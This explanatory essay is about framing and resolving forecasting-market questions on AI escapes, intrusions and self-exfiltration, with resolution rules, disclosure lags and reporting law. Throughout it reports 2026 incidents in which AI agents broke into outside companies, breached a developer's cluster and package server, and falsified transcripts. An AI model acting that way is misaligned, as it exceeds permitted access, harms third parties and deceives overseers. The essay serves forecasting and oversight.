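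A question's time window can also distort the forecast. Trading in Manifold's copy of the 2033 question closes around the end of 2029, three years before the deadline. A user who asked why was told that the date matches the closing date on Metaculus. A trader who mistook the closing date for the deadline would estimate too low a probability. At the constant rate implied by Manifold's 88%, the chance of an intrusion by the end of 2029 was about 73%.

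The start of a question's window needs as much care as the end. Manifold's question about announced thefts counts only attacks that took place after the market opened. The loss-of-control market covers all of 2026, including the months before it was created, but an incident must be publicly documented by 31 December, so one in the last week of the year could easily be documented too late to count.

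### Five questions and the incidents of 2026

The table applies five questions to the main incidents of 2026. The replication and 2045 columns are based on the full criteria. The two columns on access are based on the question titles and, for the 2033 question, Manifold's background text. The last column covers the loss of OpenAI's weights in the July attack.

| Incident | Access before 2033 | Access outside designated environment | Replication to 50 devices | High-risk access by 2045 | Confirmed loss of weights |
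|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real companies hacked in Irregular's tests | arguable | yes | no | no | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview, told to break out | no | arguable | no | no | no |
| Posts on a German wiki | arguable | arguable | no | no | no |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | yes | arguable | no | no | no |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | arguable | arguable | no | no | no |
| Hugging Face | yes | yes | no | arguable | no, so far |
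| OpenAI's compute cluster, 19 July | arguable | yes | no | no | no |
| AISI hacking challenge | arguable | arguable | no | no | no |

Ten of the sixteen cells in the two access columns are arguable, although the titles look simple. In Irregular's tests, the doubt is over the word "independently". People told the models to attack, but the models attacked real companies instead of the intended targets. One reader could say that human guidance caused the break-ins, and another could say that nobody guided the models to those companies. The question about the designated environment doesn't contain the word, so the same incidents count there without much argument.

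Mythos Preview broke out because testers told it to try, so it didn't act independently, and its internet access may have been authorised.

In the German wiki case, it is unclear whose permission matters. OpenAI had restricted its agents from posting on the web, but if the wiki accepted posts from anybody, its owner had in effect authorised the agents' posts. The Medicare case is similarly unclear. The Australian prime minister's account of an infiltration supports answering yes to a question about unauthorised access, but if OpenAI had allowed the agent to browse the web, the whole web may have been its designated environment.

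The package server belonged to OpenAI and existed to supply the agents with software. Whether it was "another computer system" depends on whether "another" means a different machine or a different owner, and whether it was outside the agents' environment depends on where OpenAI set the boundary. On 19 July, according to 80,000 Hours, agents in a separate evaluation run gained administrator access to an OpenAI compute cluster that was surely outside their assigned environment, but they still hadn't entered anyone else's systems.

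In AISI's challenge, the agents were allowed to be online and the most serious attempts failed. The question would therefore resolve yes only if some lesser action, such as using an outside account, counted as unauthorised access.

The Hugging Face attack satisfies both access questions because nobody told the agents to break into the company. Epoch AI describes the incident as a case of AIs independently taking offensive action, which is nearly the same wording as the 2033 question.

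The 2045 question is much harder to apply to the attack, because three of its conditions are in doubt. OpenAI was testing the models, so they may not have been "deployed", though the agents were acting on real systems. Hugging Face's servers aren't among the examples of high-risk systems, which include power grids and non-public stores of severe cyber exploits, but the list begins with "such as", so other systems could count. An official body must also have called the incident a serious breach, and it's unclear whether the California attorney general's lawsuit over it as a loss of control is close enough. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be 12.5%. The criteria also include advice against counting very ambiguous incidents.

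No incident meets the criteria of the replication question. An agent replicates only if it sets up further running copies of itself, and nobody has reported that any of the 1,200 or so agents on the July message board did so on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI started those agents as part of its own evaluation, so they don't count toward the question's 50 copies; if they did, every large test would be a replication event.

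One clear case is enough to resolve a yes-or-no question with a long window, so arguable cases matter more for a question about when the first event occurred. If Irregular's tests count as access outside the designated environment, the first such event of 2026 was the Claude incident in January. If a resolver excluded accidents in tests with missing barriers, the first would be one of OpenAI's cases in the summer.

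### How much of a forecast is doubt about the wording?

Forecasters have to allow for the chance that the resolver will read a clause differently than they do. Suppose a question is 95% likely to resolve yes under a loose reading and 5% likely under a strict one, and the forecaster thinks the resolver is equally likely to use either. Her forecast should be 50%. Someone who sees only that figure might think she is unsure what AI systems will do, when she is nearly certain of the answer under either reading.

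This kind of doubt seems to be common. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of Metaculus questions are annulled, compared with about 4% of the questions their own system generated. Outside experts rejected 12 of 149 of those generated questions (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Jacob Pfau, who works on AISI's alignment team, guesses that fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets are contentious, but thinks AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold are much worse. Annulment rates leave out questions that a resolver settled in a way many forecasters thought was wrong.

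### Why two wordings get different probabilities

Rewording a question can change which event it describes, how likely a qualifying report is to appear, or only how people imagine the event. A forecaster should adjust the forecast fully for the first two changes but ignore the third.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an intrusion by any AI system next year at 80%. Restricting the question to deployed systems might lower that to 30%, because she expects most intrusions to happen in tests. If the question also requires an official body to call the breach serious, and that would happen in only half of those cases, the probability falls to 15%, even though the intrusions themselves are just as likely as before. If people then read a vivid description of such a breach and say 25%, nothing about the event or how it would be reported justifies the extra ten points.

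The difference between the forecasts for the 2033 and 2045 questions is mostly justified, because the 2045 question covers a much narrower event and has a stricter rule about evidence. Manifold's price was 88% for the 2033 question, which covers any unauthorised access. Its traders gave about a 60% chance of access to restricted high-risk systems by the end of 2045. At a constant rate, that implies only about 30% over a period as long as the 2033 question's.

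Manifold's replication forecast is harder to defend. In April 2025, its markets implied an 82% chance that an AI system would spread to 50 devices before 2030, but only about a 73% chance of any unauthorised access over the same period. Spreading to 50 devices under several owners will usually involve unauthorised access, so replication should have had the lower probability, although a system could in principle replicate on rented servers without breaking into anything. Both markets were small and had different traders, so the gap may not reflect any single trader's reasoning.

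### Details make a scenario sound likelier

Psychologists have measured the same mistake in a controlled experiment. In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports geometric means of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension.

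The two answers can't both be right, because a suspension of relations after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. But the invasion supplies a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Students in the same series of experiments put the probability of a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the probability of such a flood after an earthquake in California at 3.1%.

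Escape scenarios are prone to this error because they are usually told as stories. "An agent in a hacking test steals a cloud password, rents servers and copies its weights to them" can seem more likely than "an AI system copies its weights to an outside computer" because it has a plot, but it must be less likely because it is only one way the second event could happen. Long criteria may not have the same effect, because the experiments tested stories, and a list of exclusions and evidence rules doesn't read like one.

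Another of the paper's experiments suggests a partial remedy, which is to ask for counts instead of percentages. When the researchers asked what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also suffered one, 65% of participants gave the second group the higher number. When they asked how many men out of 100, 25% did. A forecaster can similarly imagine 100 versions of the coming year and count those in which the short description comes true, then those in which the detailed one does.

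### Listing the parts raises the total

Tversky and Derek Koehler found a related effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked Stanford students to estimate the chance that a person chosen at random from the previous year's deaths had died of various causes. On average, the students gave 58% for "natural causes". When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% as a single category and 53% in total when split into accident, homicide and other unnatural causes.

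Students gave higher totals when the question listed specific causes of death, whether or not this made their estimates more accurate. The longer list improved their estimates for natural causes, which accounted for about 92% of deaths, but worsened them for unnatural causes, which accounted for about 8%.

Tversky and Koehler explain this by supposing that people weigh the support for each description, not for the event behind it. If s(A) is the support for a description A and s(B) the support for the alternative B, the judged probability of A is

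P(A) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting an event into parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the parts together get at least as much support as the whole event did. Suppose "a containment failure" has a support of 1 and "no containment failure" has 4, so the judged probability is 1/5, or 20%. If the question instead lists sandbox exits, unauthorised internet access and third-party intrusions, with supports of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 1.5 and the judged probability rises to 1.5/5.5, or 27%. The support for "no containment failure" stays at 4 because the question doesn't list the many ways a year could pass without one.

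Forecasters can test themselves by estimating the probability of a containment failure both as a whole and route by route. If the two answers differ, they may have forgotten a route in the overall estimate, or listing the routes may only have drawn their attention to ones they had already allowed for. It also helps to list the ways a failure might not happen, such as repaired test environments, pauses in risky tests and attempts that monitoring stops.

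### Longer windows barely register

In experiments described in Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), Barbara Mellers asked forecasters how likely the Assad regime was to fall within a given period, and varied only the length of that period. Ordinary forecasters hardly adjusted their answers to the length, whereas superforecasters did.

Converting the answers into hazard rates shows the size of the error. Doubling the window from three months to six cut the ordinary forecasters' implied rate almost in half, from 0.17 to 0.09 expected events a month, although the wording had no effect on how secure the regime was. For superforecasters, the implied rate fell by about 16%, from 0.054 to 0.046 a month. Some decline could be reasonable if they thought the next few weeks were especially dangerous.

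A forecaster who pays too little attention to the time window will give probabilities that are too high for short windows, too low for long ones, or both. To check for this, she can answer the question for a quarter, a year and five years in the same sitting, then convert each answer to a yearly rate. If the rate falls steeply as the window grows, she should either have a reason, such as a planned burst of risky tests, or revise her answers.

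### Rewriting "Will an AI escape by the end of 2027?"

As it stands, this question may already have its answer. OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, and "by the end of 2027" doesn't exclude the past. Nor does it specify whose systems count, what they must escape from or who has to confirm it. Three narrower questions can replace it:

1. Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an AI agent run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta get past a working technical barrier and reach the internet or a computer outside its assigned environment, without any person having told it to try?
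2. In the same period, will AI agents enter the non-public systems of ten or more organisations without those organisations' permission, without any person having chosen those organisations as targets?
3. In the same period, will an AI system copy a model's unpublished weights to a computer outside the developer's control and start a running copy there, without any person having told it to?

For all three, a report from the developer, a government agency or an outside investigator with access to the logs would count if it were published by the end of 2028. The extra year allows time for an incident from December 2027 to come to light. The start date excludes events from 2026 so that forecasters have to estimate new ones.

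The first question covers only escapes in the strict sense, so it requires a barrier that worked. It names four developers because a list is easy to check. *AI safety forecasting questions* instead defines a "leading lab" as one whose largest training run in the past two years came within a factor of 100, in computing power, of the largest ever at the time. That definition would include new companies, but applying it would require estimates of computing power, which developers often keep secret. The list is unlikely to go out of date within a one-year window.

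The second question drops the barrier requirement because it counts victims, whatever the cause of the intrusion. Permission has to come from the organisation that owns the system, which removes the doubt that arose over the German wiki. Under the clause about targets, an attack on a real company counts even if the agent was looking for a fictional one with the same name. The threshold is ten because the public cases of 2026 involved about a dozen organisations, and a threshold of one would reveal little about whether 2027 was better or worse. One connected series of break-ins could produce all ten victims. That suits an insurer, who cares about the number of victims, but someone who wants to count independent failures would have to group the victims by cause.

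The third question mentions weights so that an agent's software spreading without them doesn't count. It specifies unpublished weights because an agent can download an openly released model without anything having escaped. The existing question requires 50 devices, but this one requires only one running copy, because a developer that can't switch off a single copy has already lost control of it. However, a copy sitting unused on a stranger's server would not count until it started running.

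The three answers also constrain one another. If an agent run by one of the four developers copied its weights to an outside computer, it would normally have reached a machine beyond its assigned environment. If it got past a working barrier to do so, the first question would also resolve yes. A forecaster can therefore give the third question a higher probability than the first only if she expects self-exfiltration to happen mainly where barriers are missing or in other developers' systems.

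## Who decides whether an escape happened, and what if it is disclosed late?

After a forecasting question closes, somebody reads the evidence and rules yes or no. That ruling determines forecasters' scores or payouts, even if it is wrong. Questions about AI escapes are hard to rule on because much of the evidence is in developers' private logs and can take months to become public.

### Who rules on each platform

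On Metaculus, only staff can settle a question. Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, so staff follow the written text as closely as they can and normally disregard a question's background section. The definition of "independently" as "without human guidance" comes from background text, so staff settling the question on unauthorised access before 2033 could read the word differently.

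Staff resolve a question as "ambiguous" when they can't establish what happened, and they annul it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Neither outcome affects anyone's score. If the question were whether OpenAI's agents took a copy of its weights in July, staff might never be able to tell. By contrast, everybody agrees that Claude got online through a connection left open by mistake, but the wording of a question on "escapes" might not settle whether that counts.

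Metaculus staff also normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, according to *question writing*, a guide for authors. Nobody could digest the reports on the Hugging Face attack that quickly. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a resolution council, one or more named people who decide how the question resolves. A council of security specialists could examine the evidence properly, but forecasters would then have to predict how those particular people understand "escape".

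On Manifold, the person who creates a market decides whether an escape happened. Other people may step in if the creator is inactive and the answer is obvious. Manifold considers creators active if they have bet, commented or created a market in the past two weeks. The creator of a market that runs to 2030 or 2045 could easily lose interest in the site before the market closes, and a moderator would then have only the written criteria and old comments to go on.

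A commenter on *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* finds the average Manifold market far too vague, but also sees problems with Metaculus's stricter approach. The commenter writes that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve against the fairly clear answer because of a technicality, and that many people wouldn't bother to write questions to that standard.

Polymarket lets anyone propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market settles. If somebody objects, a new proposal is made. If that also draws an objection, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome. They can choose yes, no, unknown or too early, as Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* explains. Polymarket says a disputed settlement takes four to six days in total.

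UMA voters in the minority can lose tokens, so each has a reason to guess how the others will vote. Astral Codex Ten argues that the true answer is the most natural one for them to converge on, and that token holders also want people to keep trusting the system. But votes are weighted by tokens. *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) describes a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. One holder cast an estimated quarter of the votes, and the market resolved yes although nobody had confirmed a deal.

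About 98.5% of markets never reach the second dispute, but that figure includes markets on football scores and bitcoin prices, where there is little to dispute. Polymarket can also clarify its rules after trading has begun. These clarifications can broaden or narrow a vague term, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*. On the American version of the site, company staff decide the outcome without a token vote.

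Kalshi's staff decide the outcomes of its contracts, using sources named in the contract terms. Under the January 2025 version of the rulebook, Kalshi can refer an outcome to a review committee, whose decision is final. If nobody can determine the outcome, Kalshi may pay both sides at the last traded price. Traders have no formal appeal. In January 2026 Kalshi wrongly settled several contracts on American football, and Shepstone reports that it paid the winners in full only after the mistake drew wide attention online.

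### A price forecasts the ruling

Because traders are paid according to the ruling, the price of a contract estimates the chance of a yes ruling. That chance has two parts:

P(yes) = P(event) × P(ruled yes if it happened) + P(no event) × P(ruled yes if it did not)

Suppose the chance of an escape is 10%. For a clear question, the resolver might rule yes 98% of the time if an escape happens and 1% of the time if none does, so the chance of a yes ruling is 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 10.7%. For an ambiguous question, the two figures might be 60% and 15%, because the resolver could miss a real escape or mistake a lesser incident for one. The chance of a yes ruling is then 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 19.5%.

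| Chance of the event | Chance of a yes ruling, clear question | Chance of a yes ruling, ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 90% | 88% | 56% |

Ambiguity raises the price of a contract on an unlikely event and lowers the price of one on a likely event. In this example, the price of the ambiguous contract must stay between 15% and 60% whatever happens. News that raises the chance of an escape by ten points should raise this price by only 4.5 points.

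Anyone who can estimate the resolver's two error rates can calculate the probability of the event from the price. If h is the chance of a yes ruling when the event happens and f is the chance when it doesn't, then P(event) = (price − f) ÷ (h − f). For the ambiguous question at 19.5%, that is 0.045 ÷ 0.45, which gives the original 10%. But the result is sensitive to f. If f were 10% instead of 15%, the same price would imply a 19% chance of an escape.

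A ruling is also weaker evidence when the question is vague. A yes would mean a 92% chance that an escape had happened on the clear question, but only 31% on the ambiguous one. Someone who later builds a base rate from settled questions should therefore check the incidents themselves and not just count the yes rulings.

Metaculus does not score annulled questions, so the prospect of annulment can change a forecaster's best forecast. Suppose she puts the chance of an escape at 20%, and expects staff to annul the question half the time if one happens but never if none does. Out of 100 cases, she would expect 10 to resolve yes, 80 to resolve no, and 10 to be annulled. Her best forecast is therefore 10 out of 90, or about 11%, rather than 20%.

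### "AI", "perform" and "escape"

In December 2025, Time magazine chose the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year. 404 Media reports that traders had spent more than $6 million on Polymarket alone betting that AI would get the cover. Both Polymarket and Kalshi ruled that bets on "AI" had lost, because Time had named the people who build AI rather than AI itself.

A resolver that literal might ask what escaped. No copy of the weights is known to have left OpenAI's control in July, so a contract on whether "an AI model" would escape could resolve no, even though newspapers everywhere called the event an AI escape.

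Bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl halftime show led to a dispute in February 2026 over what counted as performing. She danced in the background and mouthed lyrics, but she had no microphone. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument, and it was unclear whether she had sung. According to Steptoe, Kalshi froze a market with over $47 million in trading and paid the last traded price, which was 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no". Polymarket ruled yes and paid in full. Its rules relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting, and most major outlets had described her as performing.

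An AI incident could divide the exchanges in the same way. The Economist and the OECD's register both used "escape" to describe what OpenAI's agents did in July. Under a rule that follows credible reporting, such headlines would probably be enough to establish an escape. A stricter rule might exclude access through a connection left open by mistake. The resolver would then need technical facts that the developer might not publish, and without them Kalshi could again pay both sides.

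Paying out at the last traded price also weakens the connection between price and probability. If traders were certain they would be paid this way, a contract would be worth whatever the last buyer had paid, and its price would carry no information about the event. Kalshi has used this method more than once. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a $21.7 million market on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's Supreme Leader. The rules made an exception for death, so after reports that he had been killed, Kalshi paid the last traded price before his death.

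The press can also change how it describes an event before the question is resolved. Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. According to Astral Codex Ten, most media at first refused to call his jacket a suit, then began to do so. The UMA voters who decided the market changed sides several times before settling on no. Accounts of AI incidents change too, as when the Hugging Face attacker turned out not to be human.

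### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

Even a perfectly worded question can be resolved incorrectly if the resolver rules before the incident is public. Eleven entries in the record of 2026 have dates precise enough to estimate the delay before disclosure. Each lag below runs from the first known event. Where only the month is known, the estimate uses the middle of the month.

| Incident | First event | Disclosed | Lag |
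|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| AISI hacking challenge | 25 July | 4 August | 10 days |
| Probing of Epoch AI's website | 20 October | 16 November | 27 days |
| OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | late August | over 5 weeks |
| Takeover of a package server | 26 June | late August | 2 months |
| Internet access during training | 26 May | late August | 3 months |
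| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 days |
| Three Claude incidents | April | 30 July | 3½ months |
| Posts on a German wiki | May | 4 September | 3½ months |
| Gemini, three companies | May | 18 September | 4 months |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | September | 8 months |

The median disclosure delay is about three months. Where the dates allow a comparison, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. Anthropic took up to three and a half months to find its first three incidents and then six days to announce them.

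The lags across all incidents are probably longer than these. An October failure that takes eight months to surface could not be in the table yet, and some failures may never surface. But several old incidents became public together because the Hugging Face attack prompted companies to search their records. If they keep searching, new incidents may surface faster.

### "Occurred" or "reported"?

Gemini's intrusions happened in May and were reported in September, so how a question about them resolves depends on its wording. A question on whether a Google model would break into an outside company during May should resolve yes, but a resolver looking for evidence on 1 June would have found none and ruled no. If the question required a report by the end of May, the correct answer would remain no, even after the September report. A question on whether intrusions would be reported in September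 would resolve yes.

A late disclosure won't necessarily reverse a ruling. Metaculus allows staff to correct resolutions that were wrong given the information available at the time. Google's announcement was new information, so a "no" from June might stand. Kalshi once settled a market on the Oscars audience using the first figure in the New York Times, and kept that result after the newspaper published a higher figure the next day. If an exchange had settled a market on the number of Anthropic's incidents in the same way, it would have paid out on three, even though a fourth emerged in September.

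A contract that names a single source can also resolve yes for an event that didn't happen. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. According to Astral Codex Ten, an unauthorised edit showed the town as captured shortly before the deadline, and the market resolved yes. Metaculus' *question checklist* guards against this by treating a question as being about what actually happened, unless its author insists on the named source. That default would protect forecasters from an error in an AI incident register such as the OECD's.

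Polymarket had its own contract on whether Khamenei would be out by 28 February 2026, and reports of his death appeared that day. Breen writes that traders then disputed whether those reports already amounted to a consensus. AI incidents are more often reported months later than hours later, so far more of them could happen before a deadline but be reported after it.

Late disclosure can spoil a question about a first event. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026. The question's author didn't know that the feature already existed, and staff resolved the question as ambiguous. A question opened in March 2026 about the first intrusion by a Claude model would have had the same flaw, because nobody had yet discovered the January incident.

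### Correcting a recent count

Epidemiologists who count recent infections allow for cases that nobody has reported yet, and the same correction works here. It needs the share of incidents that are public after a given time. In the table of lags, those shares are:

| Months since the incident | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already public | 2 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

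The six columns represent the midpoints of the past six months. Their shares add up to 39/11, or about 3.55, so six months of records contain about as many incidents as 3.55 months would if every incident became public immediately. A forecaster who knows of three independent incidents from those six months should estimate 3 ÷ 3.55, or about 0.85 a month, rather than the uncorrected 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5.

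The corrected period can replace T in the Jeffreys formula. With T = 3.55 and t = 3, the chance that another incident occurs in the next three months is 88%. For the chance that an incident both occurs and becomes public in those three months, t must also be reduced. The shares for the three months add up to 1 (2/11 + 4/11 + 5/11), so t is one month instead of three.

| What must happen in the next three months | Chance |
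|---|---|
| An incident occurs (count not corrected) | 76% |
| An incident occurs (count corrected) | 88% |
| An incident occurs and becomes public | 58% |
| An incident becomes public, whenever it occurred | 88% |

The last figure is based on the assumption that incidents have been occurring at a steady rate and are all eventually disclosed. In that case, old incidents disclosed during the window make up for new ones still undisclosed when it ends.

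If half of all incidents never become public, every share in the calculation halves. The chance that an incident occurs rises to 97%, but the two forecasts for public incidents stay at 58% and 88% because T and t shrink in the same proportion. So a forecaster needs to account for permanently hidden cases only if she wants to estimate how often incidents actually occur, or if the resolver might have access to private records.

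The shares are rough because they come from only eleven lags, and three of those are not independent, since OpenAI disclosed the incidents together. A forecaster could try versions of the table with shorter and longer lags to see how much the answer changes.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

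- Someone is killed or injured as a result of unauthorised access to a model's weights, or of their modification or exfiltration.
- Someone is killed or injured because a developer has lost control of a model.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

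Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably not qualify. Nobody has reported a death or injury from them, so they would have to qualify under the clause on deception. In Irregular's tests, Claude did not need to deceive Anthropic to get online because the connection was open. The Hugging Face attack is a closer case because agents falsified parts of some transcripts, but lawyers could dispute whether that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

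In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines for companies that sign it, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the self-exfiltration of model weights.

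The European code therefore comes closer than California's law to covering the events that forecasters ask about. It might still miss some, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. An unreleased research model carried out most of the July attack.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it occurred.

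None of these deadlines starts until somebody notices the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case, so a 15-day limit could have brought the disclosure forward by a few weeks at most.

Resolvers may not see the reports anyway. California exempts them from its public-records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. European authorities must protect confidential business information, and the code doesn't require companies to publish their incident reports. New York plans annual reports from a new state office. If California's summary listed four critical incidents, a resolver still wouldn't know which companies were involved or whether any system had got past a barrier. The resolver could use the summary to settle a question about how many incidents it listed, but not a question about escapes.
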